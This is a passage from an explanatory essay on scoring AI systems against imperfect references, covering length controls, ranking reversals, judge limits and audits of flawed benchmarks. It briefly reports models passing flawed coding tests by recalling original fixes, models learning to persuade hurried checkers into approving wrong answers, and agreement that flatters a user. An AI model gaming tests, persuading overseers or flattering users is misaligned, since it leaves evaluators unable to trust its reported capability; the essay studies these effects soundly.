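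They can separate warranted from unwarranted agreement because they add information about whether the claim was valid, which the votes lack. They also assume that raters ought to prefer a correction when the claim was invalid. That assumption is hard to dispute for arithmetic, but it is less obvious when someone describes a quarrel with a friend and votes for the answer that takes their side. That person may have wanted comfort, and the label "invalid" comes from a language model's judgement of the quarrel. The model's overall verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched the majority view among three of the researchers on 92% of 299 test items, which shows that it applies their standard.

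### Taking length out of the score

Evaluators who think that length should not count can try to remove its effect with a length control. They fit a model to all the votes between systems X and Y:

ln(chance X wins / chance Y wins) = quality of X − quality of Y + c × (length of X's answer − length of Y's).

The number c measures how strongly votes follow length. The evaluator then sets the length difference to zero and reports the result. Style controls work the same way, with more terms for features such as headings, bold type and lists.

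Suppose X gives the longer answer in 80% of its contests with Y, and the two answers always differ in length by the same amount. X wins 60% of the time when its answer is longer and 40% when it is shorter, so its raw score is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40%, or 56%. Because the two win rates are equally far from 50%, length accounts for the whole difference in the model, and X's controlled score is 50%. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that controlling for length substantially reorders the systems on real crowdsourced votes.

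But c measures only how votes vary with length. It would be the same whether voters were falling for padding or X's longer answers contained more useful advice, and in the second case controlling for length penalises X for being helpful. An evaluator could also add a term for correctness and report which system people would prefer if both were equally correct. Nobody does this, because everyone thinks correctness should count. The choice of terms depends on a normative assumption about what should count, though it looks technical.

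Experiments can partly separate the effect of an answer's length from the effects of features that accompany it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used human ratings to study deliberate changes to an answer's length, structure, jargon or flattery. Such a test can show that a feature caused raters' preference, which ordinary votes cannot, but it does not show whether the feature should have influenced them.

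Corrections to training data have the same difficulty. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that made rewards depend less on length. Both also made the reward model worse at predicting people's preferences overall and more than doubled its failures on requests where people wanted a longer answer. A person who asks for a detailed travel plan can reasonably prefer the longer one. A company that reports X's controlled score of 50% should therefore publish the raw 56% beside it and explain why it thinks length should not count for the requests in its test.

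## Whether a reference can judge a system that is better than it

A reference that contains wrong labels can penalise a system for being right. Suppose two systems answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the reference labels are right on 800 of them. Both systems get those 800 right. System A gets 50 of the other 200 right, so its accuracy is 85%. System B gets 150 of them right, so its accuracy is 95%. Scored against the reference, A gets 95% and B gets 85%, because every correct answer on those 200 questions counts as an error.

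On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers are always the same answer. Each system therefore also matches the reference wherever both are wrong.

| | Matches where both are right | Matches where both are wrong | Score against the reference | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 800 | 150 | 95% | 85% |
| System B | 800 | 50 | 85% | 95% |

The better system scores ten points lower than the worse one. A system that made no mistakes would score even lower, at 80%, and an exact copy of the reference would score 100%.

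Dorner and colleagues proved the general result. If several systems on a yes-or-no task are right wherever the reference is right, scoring them against the reference reverses their order. For a reference with accuracy r and a system with accuracy a, the score is

r + (1 − a),

so every point of real improvement costs the system a point.

With more than two options, the reference and a system can both be wrong but disagree, which weakens the effect. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of language models on one exam chose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both were wrong. At that rate, A scores 89% and B scores 83%, which is still the wrong order.

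The result assumes that the better system never fails where the reference succeeds. Real systems don't fully meet this assumption, but Dorner and colleagues cite evidence that a better classifier is usually right on most of the cases that a weaker one gets right. To illustrate the reversal, they corrected some of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, to create imaginary versions that were 5 and 10 points better. They then ranked all the versions using GPT-4's answers, which were 84% accurate, as labels.

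### How a useful reference starts to mislead

The same reference would have worked well on weaker systems. If a system improves from 600 to 700 right answers among the 800 questions that the reference gets right, its score rises by ten points, as it should. Only improvements on the other 200 questions lower the score. Evaluators could therefore rely on a reference for years before its scores become misleading, just as systems overtake it.

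A reference with random mistakes would not do this. If each label has an 80% chance of being right, whatever the question and whatever the systems answer, a system with accuracy a scores

0.8a + 0.2(1 − a),

which is 71% for A and 77% for B. The scores are too low, but the order is correct. Dorner and colleagues tested an extreme case on MMLU with labels that were right only 60% of the time and otherwise random. The ranking of ten leading models survived almost perfectly, although much more accurate labels from Llama-3 70B had scrambled it.

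A reference's accuracy is a poor guide to whether it can rank systems. Random slips by tired labellers do little harm to a ranking, but mistakes that labellers make because a question is hard do much more harm, since hard questions are where a better system is most likely to do better than the others.

### At most twice the labels

An evaluator can avoid the reversal by collecting some trusted labels and using them to correct a judge's scores, as in prediction-powered inference. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, using the judge can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by at most half.

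The saving depends on the correlation, ρ, between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, n trusted labels can be worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

labels without the judge. This holds for every method that gives an unbiased estimate and treats the judge as a black box. A correlation of 0 saves nothing, and to double the value of the labels, ρ² has to be 0.5.

A judge of a very good system finds it hard to reach even that. Suppose a system gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and the judge's verdict is also right on 900 of the 1,000. The judge makes as many mistakes as there are wrong answers to find, so its mistakes can easily drown out its discoveries. How much it helps depends on which mistakes it makes:

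| The judge's 100 mistakes | Wrong answers it catches | ρ² | What 100 trusted labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are right answers that it rejects | 100 of 100 | 0.44 | 180 |
| Half of each kind | 50 of 100 | 0.20 | 125 |
| All are wrong answers that it passes | 0 of 100 | 0 | 100 |

The theorem covers any judge whose verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the system's answers are. For such a judge, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5, and it approaches 0.5 only when both the judge and the system are almost perfect. If the system is also right on every item the judge gets right, as in the opening example, the limit falls from 2 to 1.125. In that case, with a reference that is right 80% of the time and a system that is right 90% of the time, 100 labels would be worth about 101.

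In experiments with models from 2023 and 2024, Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible saving on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, the saving stayed below a factor of two, often far below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. Letting a judge give probabilities instead of verdicts increased the saving, but not enough to pass the limit when the judge was weaker than the system. They also looked at MMLU's 57 subjects separately, since a judge that is weaker overall may be stronger in some of them. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, no subject gave a saving above a factor of two.

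Doubling the value of expert labels is useful to anyone who pays for them, but a company that hoped to replace 10,000 expert labels with a judge would still need at least 5,000. The limit applies to people as well as to models, so if crowdworkers' majority votes are less accurate than the system, their labels add little to those of experts. Högberg and colleagues note the problem of using human-made ground truth to evaluate systems meant to surpass people. The theorem depends on someone being able to supply correct labels, so if the best experts are less accurate than the system, an evaluator has nothing to correct the judge with.

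### Wrong answers in the key

Benchmarks have this problem whenever their answer keys contain mistakes. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 answers in an exam's key are wrong. A perfect system scores 95%. A system that answers 98% of the questions correctly and never repeats the key's mistakes scores 93.1%. Of the 69 answers it gave that were marked wrong, 49 are right.

Those 50 keys mattered little when systems were right half the time. They matter more as systems improve, because they make up a growing share of the apparent failures. They do even more harm when someone builds a new benchmark from those failures.

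Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs used to test image classifiers. People had relabelled its 50,000 validation images and found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Guo then looked at the 1,892 images on which all 66 classifiers disagreed with the original label. Among those with a clear verdict from the relabelling, 61% were mislabelled. Only 11% were hard images with one correctly labelled object that no classifier could name.

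The figures imply that about 21% of the mislabelled images survived this filter, compared with fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. With stricter filters, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4 each time the number of surviving images halved.

ImageNet-Hard consists of images that one model failed to classify in any of 324 zoomed crops. According to the relabelling, 32% of the images it took from ImageNet have no correct label. Yet when Guo scored models on these images against the objects that people had found, the best model's accuracy changed by only about one point, and models in the top ten moved by at most two places. Bad labels can make a benchmark's absolute scores meaningless without changing its ranking much. Having people pick out clear images after the filter also helps. ImageNet-A, another set of images that a classifier got wrong, was made this way,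 and about 10% of its labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself.

Mistakes can also spread between benchmarks. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found errors from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in later benchmarks that had reused its questions, sometimes in many generated variants. Other labels were wrong because of the rule used to build the benchmark. For example, one benchmark paired an answer that was forced to be short with a detailed answer that contained a planted flaw, and marked the short one as better even where its brevity was a worse fault than the flaw.

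### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that its makers selected partly because leading models failed them. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports an audit by FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for research. Using experts and AI tools, FutureHouse found that published literature contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers. The exam's expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully. Scale AI, which helped make the exam, later ran its own check and put the error rate at 18%.

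In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam, accepting 668 questions unchanged, repairing 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Some repairs changed only the written explanation, which does not affect scores. They then tested seven models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs. The table gives the accuracy of the top three, in per cent; "repaired questions" are those whose problem or answer changed.

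| | Whole exam, before | Whole exam, after | Repaired questions, before | Repaired questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |

All seven models gained about 8 to 11 points on the whole exam, and their order did not change. On the repaired questions alone, GPT-5.2 went from third to first. It still trailed Gemini 3 Pro on the whole exam, by 5 points instead of 7.

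Some of the gain of 30 to 40 points on repaired questions may come from how they were repaired. Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, whose model was among the seven, and they used answers from several leading models as evidence about which keys were wrong. Human experts made the final decisions, but if they sometimes deferred to an answer that several models shared, the repaired key would favour models even where it was still wrong. The gain is therefore good evidence that the old key was poor, but not an exact measure of how much it lowered the models' scores.

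### Two coding benchmarks and a mathematics exam

SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix 500 real software faults and runs hidden tests on each fix. Three engineers independently reviewed each problem before the benchmark's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a new audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws. One problem's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task never mentioned, so a good fix with a different name failed.

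The 82 or so flawed problems are 16% of the set. A model that solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Some models could apparently pass the flawed tests because they had seen the original fixes during training, so a higher score on these problems is a sign of memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI thought almost impossible, and in its written reasoning on one of them, it recalled when the software's developers had added the parameter that the tests required.

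OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro. The leading pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer inspection. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, while software engineers judged 249 broken, or 34% of the whole benchmark. Nobody inspected the unflagged tasks in the same depth, so more tasks may be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

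Some of the broken tests were too strict, which lowers scores, and others were too lax and let incomplete fixes pass, which raises them. The 30% alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the 80.3% is too high or too low.

Professional mathematicians wrote and reviewed the problems in FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics exam from the research group Epoch AI. After second reviews of a random sample, Epoch AI estimated that about 1 in 20 problems had errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 revision that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338. Some corrections may not have changed any scores, but the early reviewers had clearly missed many errors.

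An earlier correction shows that such errors lower the scores of systems able to solve the affected problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the grading program for one of the 48 private problems in the hardest tier was wrong, and five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had solved that problem. Another problem was misstated. When Epoch AI fixed it and reran every model that had scored over 10%, only two versions of GPT-5.2 got it right. Each problem is worth about two points, so the errors had lowered those two versions' scores by about four points each and left most other models' scores unchanged.

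### Weather forecasts scored against a forecast

Sensors do not remove the problem. Weather stations cover only a small part of the atmosphere, so researchers often score forecasts against a reanalysis. A reanalysis reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a short forecast from a physics-based model. The best known, ERA5, comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Developers have trained AI weather models such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast on ERA5 and scored them against it.

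In its simplest form, a reanalysis is a weighted average of a physics-based model's forecast and observations. If the model predicts 22 °C, a thermometer reads 20 °C and both get equal weight, the reanalysis gives 21 °C. Where there are no observations nearby, it gives something close to the model's 22 °C. Rainfall in ERA5 comes mostly from the model's short forecasts rather than from rain gauges.

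An AI model that learns from ERA5 can learn its errors too. The average squared distance between a forecast and the reanalysis is

F + R − 2C,

where F and R are their own average squared errors and C is the average product of the two errors. C is zero if the errors are unrelated. Suppose R is 1. One forecast has an F of 1 and errors unrelated to the reanalysis, so its distance is 2. A worse forecast has an F of 1.44 but shares many of the reanalysis's errors, with a C of 0.9, so its distance is only 0.64. The worse forecast wins easily.

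Now suppose the researchers use weather stations, whose readings have an average squared error of 4 that is unrelated to either forecast. The distances become 5 and 5.44, which ranks the forecasts correctly. Each station reading is much less accurate than the reanalysis, but the stations give a fairer comparison. However, researchers need many more readings to detect a small difference through the noise.

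Stations also have a systematic weakness because each one measures a single spot, like the sensors in Greenland, while a forecast may describe an area more than 20 kilometres across. Stations are rare at sea, too. Satellites cover the oceans but measure radiation, which researchers have to convert into temperature or humidity with another model.

Researchers comparing AI and physics-based forecasts have often scored the AI models against ERA5 and ECMWF's main forecasts against ECMWF's own current analysis, because scoring both against ERA5 would penalise the physics-based forecast for not sharing ERA5's errors. But each reference is then biased towards the forecast it is used to score. If an AI model leads when scored against ERA5 but not against station observations, it has probably learned to predict the reanalysis better than the weather.

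### Checking without solving

So far the judge has had roughly the same job as the system, but often the judge's job is much easier. For example, a person with a calculator can check two proposed factors of a large number by multiplying them, even if that person could never have found them.

This removes the main assumption behind the twofold limit. In the earlier example, the system got 100 of 1,000 answers wrong. If checking is so easy that the judge errs on only 10 of the 1,000, half of each kind, then 100 trusted labels are worth about 930, compared with 125 for the judge that erred on 100.

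Mathematicians have gone further and set exams that nobody can yet answer. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) chose 68 problems that were unsolved in August 2026 and asked AI systems for a Lean proof or disproof of each one. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and four other systems solved none. The exam has no answer key that could be wrong, but a formal statement could still misrepresent its problem. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes another set of unsolved problems, for which a program tests each proposed solution and a mathematician then confirms it.

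Without such a program, checking can cost more than solving. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. Thirty experts met for two days to grade the results, or more than one expert-day per solution. GPT-6 Astra's ten attempts cost $36 in total, and seven were correct. Experts could still judge these answers, but they could not have graded thousands of them.

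Checking an answer is also easier than producing it only if the checker notices mistakes. To reject a wrong proof, a checker may have to find a single bad line in a long argument, which the writer did not have to do. People under time pressure approve more wrong answers when a model has learned to persuade them. Automated tests are less vulnerable to persuasion, but they can miss errors they don't cover, as the lax tests in SWE-bench Pro did. For a business plan or a ten-year forecast, there may be nothing to check until the outcome is known.

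### Giving the judge a written answer

A judge that cannot solve a problem may still recognise a correct solution if it has one to compare with. *No Free Labels*, a 2025 paper by Michael Krumdick and colleagues, tested how well language models judge whether chatbot answers are correct. The models did badly on questions they could not answer themselves, even when their overall agreement with people looked high. A small model given good reference answers agreed with human graders more closely than a much stronger model given AI-written ones.

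The person who writes the reference answer also has advantages the judge lacks. An expert can spend days on one question, look things up and ask colleagues. Sometimes the expert can work backwards, for example by choosing two large primes and asking for the factors of their product. A reference answer can therefore be far better than anything its author could produce in an exam.

But the judge now depends on whoever wrote the reference answer. If that answer is wrong, a judge that follows it will reject the right one, and the more closely it follows the reference, the more reliably it will make this mistake. This is how the faults in Humanity's Last Exam could lower models' scores so much. A single reference answer also works badly when there are several good ones. In SWE-bench Verified, the tests came from one programmer's fix and rejected other fixes that worked.

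### Letting systems object

When a strong system disagrees with the reference, the reference may be wrong, so evaluators can send those cases to reviewers. In the opening example, system B disagrees with the reference on 150 questions and is right every time. If the reviewers can recognise the right answer when they see both answers, they will correct 150 labels and raise the reference's accuracy from 80% to 95%.

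The scores depend on whose objections the reviewers look at:

| Objections reviewed | System A's score | System B's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 85% |
| A's only | 100% | 90% |
| B's only | 90% | 100% |
| Both | 90% | 100% |

Reviewing only A's objections corrects 50 labels, which makes the reference more accurate but leaves the worse system ahead. The system whose objections the reviewers accept always scores 100%, because the only mistakes left in the reference are ones that system also makes. A company that checks a benchmark only where its own model fails will make the benchmark more accurate but also inflate its own model's score. Reviewing every system's objections ranks the systems correctly here, although both scores are still five points too high.

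Reviewers who accept bad objections would make matters worse, and AI reviewers don't agree on which objections are good. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examined the human comparisons of chatbot answers in HH-RLHF. An automatic method flagged 450 suspicious pairs in the test set, and Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed labelling errors in 191 of them. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the same pairs. At least two of the three models agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on only 38. The models differed mainly in how readily they called a label wrong. Which answer is better can also be a matter of taste, so even a unanimous verdict may only replace people's standard with the models'.

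AI reviewers can also miss errors. Guo had two models check ImageNet-A for wrong labels, and they found errors in 4% of the images. A person who labelled the images without seeing the original labels found errors in 10%.

Objections work best where the reviewers can settle each case by a different method, such as running the program or checking the proof. Even then, objections reveal only the mistakes in the reference that at least one system avoids. After the reviewers have settled all of B's objections, the reference is still wrong on the 50 questions that neither system got right.
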